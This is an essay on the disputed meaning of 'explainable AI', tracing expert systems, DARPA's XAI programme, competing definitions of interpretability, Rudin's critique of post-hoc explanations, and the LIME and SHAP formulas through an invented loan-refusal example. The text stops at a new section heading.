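# The dispute over the term "explainable AI" and the proposal to say "understandable AI"

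## Up to 2016: how explanation became a goal of AI research

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research on methods for making an AI system or one of its outputs intelligible to people. The label spread after August 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, called for proposals under that name. The label has had critics for nearly as long. Some complain that researchers do not agree on what "explainable" means, others that the methods under the label share no theory, and some would replace the term with "understandable AI". These complaints are separate, though people often combine them. A field can have a good theory without a precise definition of its subject, or the reverse, and a new name might solve neither problem.

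### The refused loan

Suppose that a bank scores loan applications with a model trained on its past loans. The score runs from 0 to 1, the bank lends at 0.5 or above, and one applicant gets 0.38. She asks why. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

A feature attribution would give each item on her form a number for how much it raised or lowered her score. Starting from the average applicant's score of 0.58, her two missed payments subtracted 0.15, her debts subtracted 0.10, and her long spell in one job added 0.05. A saliency map shades the parts of an image that most affected the score, so it would help only if the model had read an image, such as a scan of her payslip. A surrogate model is a simpler model built to imitate the complicated one, and in her case it might be a single rule that refuses anyone who has missed more than one payment and owes more than a third of a year's income.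 A counterfactual explanation would name a change that would have reversed the decision, for instance that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment and 2,000 less in debt.

All of these could be correct at once, and researchers call all of them explanations, but they differ in kind. The attribution divides up a number. The map marks a place, and she has to work out what is there. The rule belongs to a different model, which can reach the same answer as the bank's model in a different way, and the counterfactual is about an application she never made. Which explanation is best depends on what she wants it for. If she means to apply again next year, the counterfactual is probably the most useful, but it is of very little use if she suspects that the bank treats people like her unfairly. She may also have been asking why missed payments *ought* to count against a borrower, and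 none of the four answers that question. Most of the later dispute over the word "explainable" comes from this variety of answers.

The bank's model is a *black box* if people cannot follow how it gets from the form to the score. That can happen because the model is too complex for anyone to follow, or because the bank (or the firm that sold it the model) keeps the workings secret. The two cases look alike to the applicant, although a secret model might be very simple.

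The explanations above are all *post-hoc*, meaning that a separate method produces them after training without changing the model. The bank could instead use a model that is *interpretable by design*, such as a short table that adds or subtracts points for each item on the form. The table itself shows how the score was calculated, so no second method is needed to explain it. Some authors use "interpretable" only for such models, while others treat it as a synonym of "explainable".

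Finally, an explanation is *local* if it accounts for one output and *global* if it accounts for the model as a whole. The applicant's attribution and her counterfactual are local. The surrogate rule is global if it imitates the model over all applications, but local if an analyst fits it only to applications that closely resemble hers. A local explanation that accounts well for her output may not apply to another applicant's.

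### Programs that showed their rules

The wish for explanations is much older than the AI models that now prompt it. In the 1970s and 1980s, much AI research went into expert systems, programs that applied human-written rules to problems that normally require a specialist. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s, advised physicians on antimicrobial drugs for patients with bacteraemia or meningitis. When it requested a fact about the patient, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that required that fact. Typing WHY again moved one step up the chain of reasoning, and so on up to the top goal. Physicians could also ask how the program had reached a conclusion and see the rules that had led to it.

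The builders had a practical reason to make their programs explain themselves. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) argued that experts and lay people alike are more likely to accept a program's advice if the program can explain what it does. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1984), a book chapter, started from the same claim and asked what types of explanation a rule-based system should give and what knowledge it would need to give them. Physicians seem to have wanted explanations too. Darlington (2008) cites a study in which they ranked explanation first among the requirements for a medical advice-giving system. He adds that few expert systems met this requirement acceptably, and that research on healthcare systems had largely neglected explanation since MYCIN.

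MYCIN explained its reasoning with a trace, a record of the rules it had applied. For a rule-based program, such a trace is accurate because it shows the rules that produced the result. But as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* recounts, Randall Davis, who developed the explanation facility, pointed out in 1976 that MYCIN lacked the knowledge to answer other meanings of "why". Its rules carried no justifications. A physician who asked why the program wanted to know the shape of an organism could see the rule that used the shape, but the program could not tell her why shape mattered to the diagnosis. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* traced this gap to the rules themselves. A rule that links a finding to a disease condenses part of an underlying model of the disease, and only that model can justify the rule. The paper's remedy was to write out the missing knowledge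 so that people could better understand and modify the program.

The loan applicant was not told why missed payments should count. An earlier program had left a similar question unanswered, even though every one of its rules could be inspected. For the dispute, this means that opacity cannot be the whole problem, since a person can see exactly what a system did and still lack the explanation she wanted.

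MYCIN's successors addressed some of its gaps. GUIDON added teaching rules to MYCIN's medical rules so that students could learn the strategy of a diagnosis as well as its steps. Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) explained the knowledge base itself. By 1990 researchers distinguished between explaining the inferences in a particular case, explaining the program's knowledge, and explaining its strategy for choosing what to do next. This is similar to today's distinction between local and global explanations. However, almost all the commercial software for building expert systems offered only a trace of the inferences in a single case.

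A neural network cannot provide even a trace, because it has no written rules to display. It stores what it learns from examples as a large set of numerical weights. In the 1990s researchers began to study whether they could extract rules from a trained network, as a set of if-then statements that would reproduce its behaviour. Such a set of rules is an early form of the surrogate model. MYCIN used its rules to produce its advice, whereas a network runs without the rules extracted from it. Those rules are a hypothesis about the network, so somebody has to check how faithfully they reflect what it does.

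### The name

Histories of the field usually credit the phrase "explainable AI" to van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. They abbreviated it to XAI but did not claim to have coined it, and it is hard to establish whether anyone used it before them. The adjective "explainable" was older. It appeared in the name of the Explainable Expert System, built by Swartout, Paris and Moore in the early 1990s, which van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso listed among the work that had motivated them.

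Their system was part of *Full Spectrum Command*, a computer game the US Army used to train infantry captains. Trainees planned a mission for a company of about 120 soldiers, watched software steer the soldiers through it, and then reviewed the result. They found it hard to tell whether a failure came from their own orders or from the software, so the review let them click on any of their soldiers and pick a question about his platoon from a menu. The game then filled in a ready-made English sentence with details from its log of the mission.

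The menu had five questions: what the platoon's mission was, how far it had got, how the platoon was organised, how many soldiers it had, and how much ammunition was left. None was a "why" question. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledged that the software contained the instruction to secure a building's perimeter before assaulting the building, but not the reason for that sequence, so the game could not explain it to a trainee. Davis had made the same complaint about MYCIN nearly thirty years earlier. Van Lent's team preferred to give the software the first principles of infantry tactics and let it derive the behaviour from them, because the explanation and the behaviour would then come from the same source and would have to match.

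Early versions also explained what the smaller units were doing. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep the captains' attention on their platoons and partly because the explanations had exposed behaviour that went against Army doctrine. The Army's 2003 evaluation of the game did not report on the explanation feature, so the first system known to have carried the name XAI went into use without published evidence that it improved anyone's understanding.

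Van Lent and colleagues also described an older military program, Johnson's *Debrief* (1994), which explained the decisions of simulated pilots. It recreated the situation in which a pilot had made a decision, then altered one aspect after another to find which changes would have led to a different decision. The counterfactual about the loan uses the same idea.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA posted its call on 10 August 2016. Eight days later, McGill University's *A new research trend* (2016), a short news item, introduced the programme with software that might decide on readers' bank loans or job applications before mentioning missiles and drones. The call itself, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), is about soldiers and analysts. It treats the difficulty of explaining AI systems as partly a result of AI's success. Early systems reasoned with symbols that people could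 more or less read, and a trace of the steps could serve as the basis of an explanation, but those systems were expensive to build and failed under complex real-world conditions. The methods that replaced them, including deep neural networks, build models of the world in their own internal representations. These methods work better but are harder for people to follow.

DARPA drew three research questions from this: how to produce more explainable models, how to design the interface that presents the explanation to the user, and what psychological requirements an effective explanation must meet. It sketched three strategies for the first question.

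| Strategy | What researchers would do |
|---|---|
| Deep explanation | Alter deep neural networks so that they learn features that are easier to explain, or train a second network to generate explanations |
| Interpretable models | Use other learning methods, whose models have a structure that people can follow |
| Model induction | Treat any model as a black box, experiment on its inputs and outputs, and infer an approximate model that is explainable |

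In this scheme, "interpretable" names one route to explainability, and post-hoc surrogates are another. DARPA was not strict about how closely a surrogate had to match the original model. Under model induction, DARPA suggests in its call that richer techniques might use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Such explanations can be plausible without being faithful to that reasoning, but DARPA does not dwell on the difference.

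The programme assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his slides for prospective bidders, plotted learning methods on both scales. The chart showed the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, as generally the least explainable, and the most explainable, such as decision trees, as less accurate. Gunning, who managed the programme, marked the explainability scale "notional", so the chart records an expectation, not a measurement. When the programme ended in 2021, its managers reported some contrary evidence that training a system to produce explanations can also improve its performance.

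In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha give the agency's definition of explainable AI: systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey an understanding of how they will behave in future. They list "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" as alternative terms and give two reasons for choosing "explainable". The first is that the programme aimed to create AI that people can better understand, and effective explanations, from which it took its name, were the means. The second is that the team was interested in the psychology of how people explain things to one another, on which the social sciences had a large literature.

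The wording of the call supports this. In the paragraph on the programme's scope, DARPA uses "understand" or "understanding" five times and "explanation" once. For example, an intelligence analyst needs to understand why an algorithm has flagged some activity, and a test operator needs to understand why an autonomous system decides as it does. Gunning made the same point with two lists. He gave six questions from a puzzled user about the systems of the time, beginning with "Why did you do that?", and six statements by the same user about the systems DARPA hoped for, beginning with "I understand why". Each statement is about what the user now understands or knows.

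DARPA proposed measuring the user's satisfaction, whether her mental model of the system is right, whether she does her task better, and whether she trusts the system when she should. Under the mental model, Gunning listed understanding individual decisions separately from understanding the overall model, which applies the distinction between local and global to the user's understanding. The 2016 call allowed fully automated checks alongside tests with people. By 2019, Gunning and Aha held that automatic measurement would be convenient but that experiments with users were necessary, because the effectiveness of an explanation depends on how it helps them.

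The technical part of DARPA's call does not define an explanation. DARPA made that a research task. When work began in May 2017, eleven teams set out to build explainable systems. A twelfth was to summarise what psychologists knew about explanation and turn it into a computational model that could predict which explanations would be effective. This team surveyed the literature and produced descriptive models of the process of explaining, but could not build the computational model.

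## 2016 to 2021: competing definitions of explanation and interpretability

DARPA left it to its contractors to define "explanation". The term "interpretable" was no better defined. Two months before DARPA's call, Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without saying what that meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or there was no agreed definition and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". After reviewing the literature, he concluded that there was no agreed definition.

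### Properties of the model

Lipton was responding to the claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which sounds easy to follow. Lipton argued that whether it is depends on what one means by following a model, and he distinguished three kinds of transparency.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own, as when someone can describe a single branch of a decision tree in plain words. *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For example, people can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, but have no such guarantee for modern deep learning.

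Linear models have the advantage in algorithmic transparency. But nobody can simulate a linear model with thousands of inputs, and the model is no longer decomposable either if engineers have heavily processed the inputs to get good predictions. A compact neural network may be easier to work through than a very deep decision tree. Even a readable weight can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

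Lipton put post-hoc explanations in a separate category because they can be informative without showing how the model works. People explain their own decisions this way, and we accept their reasons even though nobody can simulate a brain. But Lipton was wary of such explanations. College admissions staff have attributed decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when, according to journalists and social scientists he cites, those words often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A developer who tunes explanations until users are happy with them could similarly end up with plausible but misleading ones.

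Lipton argued that people want more than accurate predictions because the usual test scores can leave out something they care about. He cited a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct for the data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given patients with asthma less care, and the model's accuracy on past patients would not have revealed the problem.

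He argued that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should say in which sense, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc method should state its purpose and show that the method serves it. He did not propose a single definition to replace the several he had found.

### Definitions that need a person

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) drew on a dictionary to define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". This definition depends mostly on the word "understandable", which they did not define, and they conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. They focused on how to test for interpretability because, in their view, researchers had been relying on the idea that you know it when you see it.

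Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding test uses real people on the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose, researchers should check whether doctors diagnose better with it, and compare it with explanations that other humans produce. A less demanding test uses lay people and a simplified task. Participants might predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say how the input would have to change for the output to change. The least demanding test involves no people and measures a stand-in, such as the number of rules in the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this test most appropriate when experiments with people had already validated that kind of model.

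They hoped the results would eventually show what interpretability consists of. One could fill a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and performance in the cells, then look for the hidden factors that make some methods suit some tasks. They acknowledged that each cell would require its own expensive experiment.

In a 2018 survey of methods for explaining black boxes, Guidotti and colleagues found no agreement on what an explanation is. According to Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, they classified methods by the problem each one solves, with global and local surrogates in separate classes. The survey literature describes an explanation as an interface between people and a decision-maker that must be both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible. A proxy can easily meet one requirement and fail the other, since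 adding rules to a surrogate usually makes it more accurate but harder to read.

Miller (2019) drew on social science research into how people explain things to one another. He adopted an earlier definition, the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and argued that people's "why" questions are contrastive. The loan applicant may want to know why the bank refused her rather than lending to her, or why it refused her but lent to her brother, who owes more, and the two questions need different answers. People also want only a few of an event's causes, and when several events would explain it equally well, the most recent tends to satisfy them best. Explaining is also social, because it happens in a conversation where the listener can ask further questions. By this standard, a complete and accurate record of the bank's calculation could still be a bad explanation.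 Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, credit Miller with reshaping the field, because so much later work paid attention to the person receiving the explanation.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) made the audience part of the definition in their survey of about 400 contributions, which has the same main title as Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They thought Gunning's description of the field was incomplete because it mentioned understanding and trust but left out other purposes, such as fairness and the search for causes. They instead defined an AI system as explainable to a particular audience if the details or reasons it gives them make its functioning clear or easy to understand. Before giving this definition, they compared understandability, comprehensibility, interpretability, explainability and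 transparency, and concluded that understandability was the most essential because the others depend on it.

The survey's definition of understandability is inconsistent. It first defines the term as the characteristic that lets a human understand how a model works without an account of its internal structure. A few lines later, understandability measures how well a human can understand a *decision* made by the model. An applicant may understand why the bank refused her but have no idea how the model treats anyone else. The survey also criticizes researchers for using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but the section that its outline says will give a new definition of interpretability defines explainability instead. This is a small slip in a long paper, but it shows how hard the words are to keep apart, even for people who are trying.

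By 2021 there were enough definitions for Sokol and Flach to collect them. They list seventeen or so terms that researchers often use interchangeably, and several definitions that go in circles, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it". Their own proposal takes the form of an equation, which *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* prints as follows:

$$\texttt{Explainability} = \underbrace{\texttt{Reasoning}\left(\texttt{Transparency} \mid \texttt{Background Knowledge}\right)}_{\textit{understanding}}$$

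Transparency here means some insight into how the system works, however complicated. Background knowledge is what the person brings to it, and reasoning, by either the person or an algorithm, turns the insight into understanding. The equation means that transparency alone is not enough for understanding. An object falling off a table is perfectly transparent, for example, but how well an observer understands the fall depends on how much physics she knows. The vertical bar looks like the one in conditional probability, but Sokol and Flach attach no quantities to the terms, so the equation can't be used to calculate anything.

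They suggest checking whether someone has understood by questioning her, much as a teacher examines a pupil. They add that a person can memorise and repeat an explanation without being able to apply it to a new case. Two years later, Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, replaced "Background Knowledge" in the equation with "Context", so that it also covered the setting in which people use the system.

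| Whose definition | Term | What counts as success | Can one system pass for one person and fail for another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Simulatability (one of several senses) | A person can work through the whole model in reasonable time | Only within limits, since nobody can do very long calculations |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretability | People perform better with the explanation, or can predict the model | Yes |
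| Guidotti and colleagues | Explanation | The proxy matches the black box, and people can follow the proxy | On comprehension, yes; on accuracy, no |
| Miller | Explanation | The answer fits the question that the person had in mind | Yes |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Explainability | The audience finds the system's functioning clear or easy to understand | Yes |
| Sokol and Flach | Explainability | The person gains understanding that she can apply | Yes |

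### One tree and one network

It could be that these definitions differ in wording and agree on cases. A simple comparison suggests that they do not. Suppose that the bank's model, which gave the applicant 0.38, is a deep neural network with several million weights. The bank sends her the counterfactual with her refusal, so she knows that one fewer missed payment and 2,000 less in debt would have got her the loan. A rival bank uses a decision tree with two levels. It first asks whether the applicant has been a customer for at least two years. If she has, the bank refuses her for two or more missed payments, and if she has not, it refuses her for even one. This bank refuses her too, and sends her a drawing of the tree. (Both systems are invented.)

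The tree meets Lipton's standard of simulatability because anyone can work through it in a few seconds. The network doesn't meet it because its calculation is too long for a person to work through, and a letter from the bank explaining the decision would not make it shorter.

Both the network and the tree could meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition. In one of their suggested tests, people see an explanation, an input and an output, and must say what would have to change for the output to change. The applicant can do this for the network because the answer is in the letter. But if researchers use another of the suggested tests and ask her to predict the network's decision on a stranger's form, the letter will be of little help and the tree will do far better. So the result depends on which test the researchers choose, even within this one definition.

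If the applicant is the audience in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, and she has never seen a decision tree, she may misread one. Sokol and Flach report an experiment by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training took the feature at the top of a tree to be the most important. If she makes that mistake, she will think the rival bank refused her for being too new a customer. How long she had been a customer made no difference, because with two missed payments she would have failed on either branch. The letter about the network is therefore clearer to her than the drawing of the tree, though the reverse is probably true for a loan officer who reads trees every day.

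Depending on the definition, one of the two systems passes and the other fails, both pass, or the result changes with the reader. This doesn't make any of the definitions wrong. Simulatability is a sensible requirement if a regulator has to check the whole model, but it would be odd to impose it on a letter to a customer. Still, a researcher who reports that her system is "explainable" tells her readers very little until she says which definition she means, which was Lipton's original complaint.

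### Rudin: explanations must be wrong

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguished "interpretable" from "explainable" more sharply than anyone before her. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a model *interpretable* if its designers have constrained its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. For example, they might require that a risk score never go down as the number of missed payments goes up. She does not think one definition can cover every field. She uses *explainable* machine learning to mean leaving the model as a black box and building a second model to explain it. DARPA treated interpretable models as one of three routes to explainable AI, but Rudin thinks people should use them instead of explainable AI, at least where the stakes are high.

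She argues that choosing an interpretable model sacrifices less accuracy than people think. She called DARPA's chart of accuracy against explainability fictional because it was not based on data. When the inputs are meaningful features, she argues, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts equally well. In a project on New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. These examples all involve tables of meaningful features. For images, she accepts that deep learning brought major gains and that interpretability is much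 harder to define, but she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy.

Rudin argues that "explanations must be wrong." If an explanation were completely faithful to the original model, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. Since people do keep the original, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. An explanation model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and if people can't tell when it is wrong, they can't trust either the explanation or the black box.

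This seems right to me for a surrogate that stands in for the whole model. If the bank uses a surrogate with 90% agreement to explain its decisions to 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them will read a reason for a decision that the bank's model did not make. If someone found a surrogate that people could follow and that agreed with the network on every possible application, the bank should use it instead of the network.

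The cases where the bank's two models agree should worry it more than the 10% where they don't. The bank can find the disagreements by running both models on each applicant, but two models that agree may have reached the same answer in different ways. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history and never uses race. Race is correlated with both, so a fairly accurate surrogate could contain the rule that the model predicts someone will be arrested because he is black. The surrogate would match the model's predictions but misstate how it makes them. Rudin thinks something like this happened when ProPublica, a US news organisation, fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. In her view, COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlations with age and criminal history.

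The argument is much weaker against a statement that is not a substitute for the model. The applicant's counterfactual compares her form with one showing a smaller debt and one fewer missed payment. The bank can check it by running the second form through the network. If the score is 0.5 or above, the counterfactual is true, with no remaining 10% of cases in which it is wrong, and nobody could use it to replace the network. Sokol and Vogt make the general point that counterfactuals are true of the model's behaviour, even though a separate algorithm usually generates them. They add that counterfactuals give only a partial view that does not carry over to other cases. The same holds for a graph of how the score changes as one item on the form varies. In *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, Buijsman (2023) responds similarly to a different argument, by Durán and Jongsma, that every explanation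 tool would need another tool to verify it. He says counterfactuals and heatmaps correctly represent part of what the algorithm does, even if they fail to make it transparent.

Rudin also objects that partial truths can leave out too much to be useful. In her example, a saliency map explaining why a network might classify an image of a dog as a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map explaining why it might classify the image as a transverse flute. Both maps may correctly show which parts of the image the network uses, but neither shows how it uses them. I think this is a better objection than the slogan, though it applies to particular explanations for particular purposes. It is a strong objection to the saliency map, but it barely applies to the counterfactual if the applicant only wants to know how to get a loan next year.

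Rudin also wanted to call approximations of a black box "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of "explanations". Mittelstadt partly agreed. He found it confusing that researchers call the approximating model itself an explanation, when philosophers usually mean a statement about the causes of something. But he still saw such models as tools for deriving explanatory statements about the original model. People then have to check the quality of each statement, and a local approximation only supports statements about the small region it covers.

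The change did not catch on quickly. Three years later, Rudin and five colleagues complained in a survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that review papers had "universally failed" to separate explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model. They wrote that papers with "explainability" in the title were sometimes about interpretability, and vice versa, and admitted that even they found the literature hard to follow.

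Another reply questions whether Rudin's interpretable models can do without explanations. Sokol and Vogt point out that a decision tree stays transparent as it grows, but at some size people can no longer make sense of it. An algorithm can then compare two neighbouring endpoints of the tree and report what separates them, which gives a counterfactual explanation. This explanation is produced after training, but it is entirely faithful because the algorithm reads it directly from the tree. Rudin had noted in passing that a very large model can come with small explanations of its relevant parts. If so, the trustworthiness of an explanation depends more on where its information comes from than on whether it was produced before or after training. Sokol and Vogt therefore distinguish between explanations drawn directly from the model and those that rely on a separate model or a different representation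 of the data. Rudin's warning about surrogate models still holds, but "post-hoc" is a poor name for the problem with them.

### Krishnan: who needs it?

Rudin thought that people were seeking interpretability in the wrong way. In a 2020 paper called *Against Interpretability*, the philosopher Maya Krishnan asked whether they needed to seek it at all. According to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), also titled *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan thinks that the concept is unclear and that people mostly want interpretability as a means to something else, which they can often get in other ways.

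She considers each end separately. On some respectable theories of knowledge, a reliable process is enough to justify believing a model's output, whether or not anyone can see the reasons for the output. To prevent discrimination, people can measure the outcomes for different groups and inspect the training data. To weigh the model's output against a human judgement, it helps to know which features the model tracks, and testing can reveal that without anyone following the calculation. She allows that science may be an exception, because it aims to find causal explanations, and that the public may refuse to accept opaque systems even when it would be justified in trusting them.

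Buijsman answers these points separately and admits that he cannot rebut them all. On discrimination he largely agrees with her, adding only that fairness measures might miss something in practice. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already given a reason to expect this when they argued that the need for interpretability comes from *incompleteness*, meaning that nobody can fully write down what the system ought to do. A bank can measure outcomes for every group it has thought of, but people discover some biases only later, as they did with Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of gender bias in numerical representations of words. It is unclear whether an explanation would have revealed such a bias sooner. The two sides also partly agree, since Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that many systems, such as postal code sorting, need no explanation, either because errors do little harm or because long use has shown that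 the system works.

Buijsman's stronger reply is about single decisions, because a model can be reliable on average but unreliable for unusual people. Software can flag an applicant as unusual, but the bank can't learn from the flag whether the model handled her form sensibly. It might learn this by looking at the reasons for the decision. He admits that it is partly an empirical question whether people spot more mistakes when they understand why an algorithm gave its output.

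He makes a related point about disagreement. If a loan officer would lend to the applicant and the network would not, the bank cannot decide which to believe just from knowing that both considered her missed payments and debts. If two officers disagreed in this way, their manager would ask each of them why. Buijsman thinks that input features and accuracy figures cannot fully replace reasons here, and he adds further ends that Krishnan's alternatives may not serve, such as letting people contest a decision or helping developers find faults. He shows that the arguments against requiring explainability do not rule it out, but he says plainly that he has not shown it to be required.

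Her remaining complaint is about the concept. She argues that calling a system interpretable if people can understand it doesn't help unless somebody says what "understand" means for an algorithm, and whether people are supposed to understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the justification for it. These are easy to confuse, but a causal account of how signals passed through a network does not justify the network's answer, just as a person does not give her reasons by describing how her neurons fired. The loan applicant who wants to know why missed payments *ought* to count is asking for a justification.

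Lipton's advice to state the definition each time would meet much of Krishnan's objection, and Pedeferri notes that she claims no decisive case for abandoning the concepts. But her objection applies to "understandable" at least as much as to "interpretable", since "understandable" is the word she found unhelpful. Anyone who prefers that word still has to say whether they mean that the output, the mechanism or the justification can be understood.

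## 2017 to 2026: attempts to unify the methods in one mathematical theory

While some researchers argued about definitions, others looked for mathematics that would cover the methods, whatever people called them. Their papers use the word "unify" for at least three achievements. The easiest is a common formula, which shows that the methods are the same calculation with different settings. A common purpose is harder, because every method would have to answer the same question. A common standard of correctness is the hardest, and it would let the refused loan applicant find out which of two explanations of her score is wrong.

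A formula doesn't bring the other two with it. The mean of a set of house prices is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the prices, and the median is the number with the smallest total absolute distance. One formula covers both, but it doesn't tell a buyer which average she needs. (Unifying methods in this way is also a different matter from the philosopher Philip Kitcher's theory that scientific explanations work by unifying phenomena.)

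### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, explains one output by imitating the model close to that output. For an image, it divides the picture into patches and makes many copies, blanking out a different selection of patches in each by filling them with the average of their surroundings. It runs the model on every copy and then fits a linear equation that predicts the model's output from which patches are present. Each patch's coefficient is its share in the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the equation $g$ that minimises

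$$L(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the model, $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates it, $\pi$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalises long equations. For text, the copies leave out words instead of patches.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all produce an equation of the same form:

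$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, $\phi_i$ is the number the method attributes to that feature, and $\phi_0$ is the output when every feature is missing. The loan applicant's attribution has this form, with the average applicant's score as $\phi_0$. Two of the other methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass credit for an output backwards through the layers of a neural network. The remaining three use ideas from game theory.

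The borrowed idea is the Shapley value, which dates from 1953 and divides the winnings of a game among players who cooperated. Imagine the features arriving one at a time, and note how much each changes the output when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

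$F$ is the set of all features, $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Lundberg and Lee's main theorem is that, in an equation of that form, only these numbers have all three of the following properties. Under *local accuracy*, the numbers and the starting value add up to the model's output. Under *missingness*, a feature that is absent from the input gets zero. Under *consistency*, if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its number must be at least as high in the first model as in the second. LIME has the right form, but its weights $\pi$ come from a rule of thumb, so its numbers can violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

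Lundberg and Lee then worked out which weights would make LIME's regression return Shapley values. With four features, a copy that keeps one or three of them gets a weight of 1/4, and a copy that keeps two gets 1/8. The complete input and the empty one get infinite weight, so the equation must match the model exactly for these two inputs. This version, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values from a sample of copies. An exact calculation for a model with 30 features would generally require evaluating more than a billion subsets.

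The methods therefore share a formula, and only one way of dividing up the total within it satisfies all three properties, which makes that division something like a standard. But the theorem holds only once somebody has decided how to represent a missing feature, since most models can't run on incomplete inputs. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's approach, uses the model's average output over inputs that share the features still present. In practice it often simplifies this calculation by assuming that the features are independent. An analyst who replaces missing features with zeros instead will also get a unique set of Shapley values, but they may be quite different.

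### Two features multiplied together

A small model shows how much depends on this decision. Suppose a bank lends only to people with both a steady income and a clean payment record. Let $x_1$ be 1 for a steady income and $x_2$ be 1 for a clean record, and 0 otherwise. The model is then $f = x_1 x_2$, where an output of 1 means a loan. If an applicant has both and gets the loan, how much did each feature contribute?

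When the baseline is $(0,0)$, an applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean record, adding income first leaves the output at 0, and adding the record then raises it to 1. In the other order, the record adds nothing and income adds 1. Each feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 0.5. A different method removes one feature at a time from the complete application. Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each gets 1. If the baseline is instead $(0,1)$, an applicant with a clean record but no steady income, income adds 1 in either order and the record adds nothing, because the baseline applicant also has a clean record. The Shapley values are then 1 for income and 0 for the record.

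| Calculation | Income | Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | How should the two features share the difference between her and someone with neither? |
| Remove one at a time, baseline (0,0) | 1 | 1 | Would she have been refused without this feature alone? |
| Add one at a time, baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0 | Would this feature alone have got a loan for someone with neither? |
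| Shapley values, baseline (0,1) | 1 | 0 | What separates her from someone with a clean record and no steady income? |

All four rows are correct, and the formula already describes the model completely. The rows differ only because the questions differ. This is Miller's point about contrastive questions, with the baseline as the "rather than" part of the question.

Correlated features cause the same problem less obviously. Suppose that another bank's model looks only at income and ignores postcodes, but that in its data a steady income and a certain postcode always go together, and half of the applicants have both. The average output is 0.5, and an applicant with both gets 1. If a missing income takes its average value among people with her postcode, then the postcode alone predicts the output, and the two features get 0.25 each. If the missing income takes its average over all applicants,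 income gets 0.5 and the postcode gets 0. The first calculation correctly shows that the postcode predicts the output, but it would badly mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether the model uses postcodes. Rudin's dispute with ProPublica over COMPAS and race depended on the same distinction between what predicts a model's output and what the model uses.

### Explaining by removal

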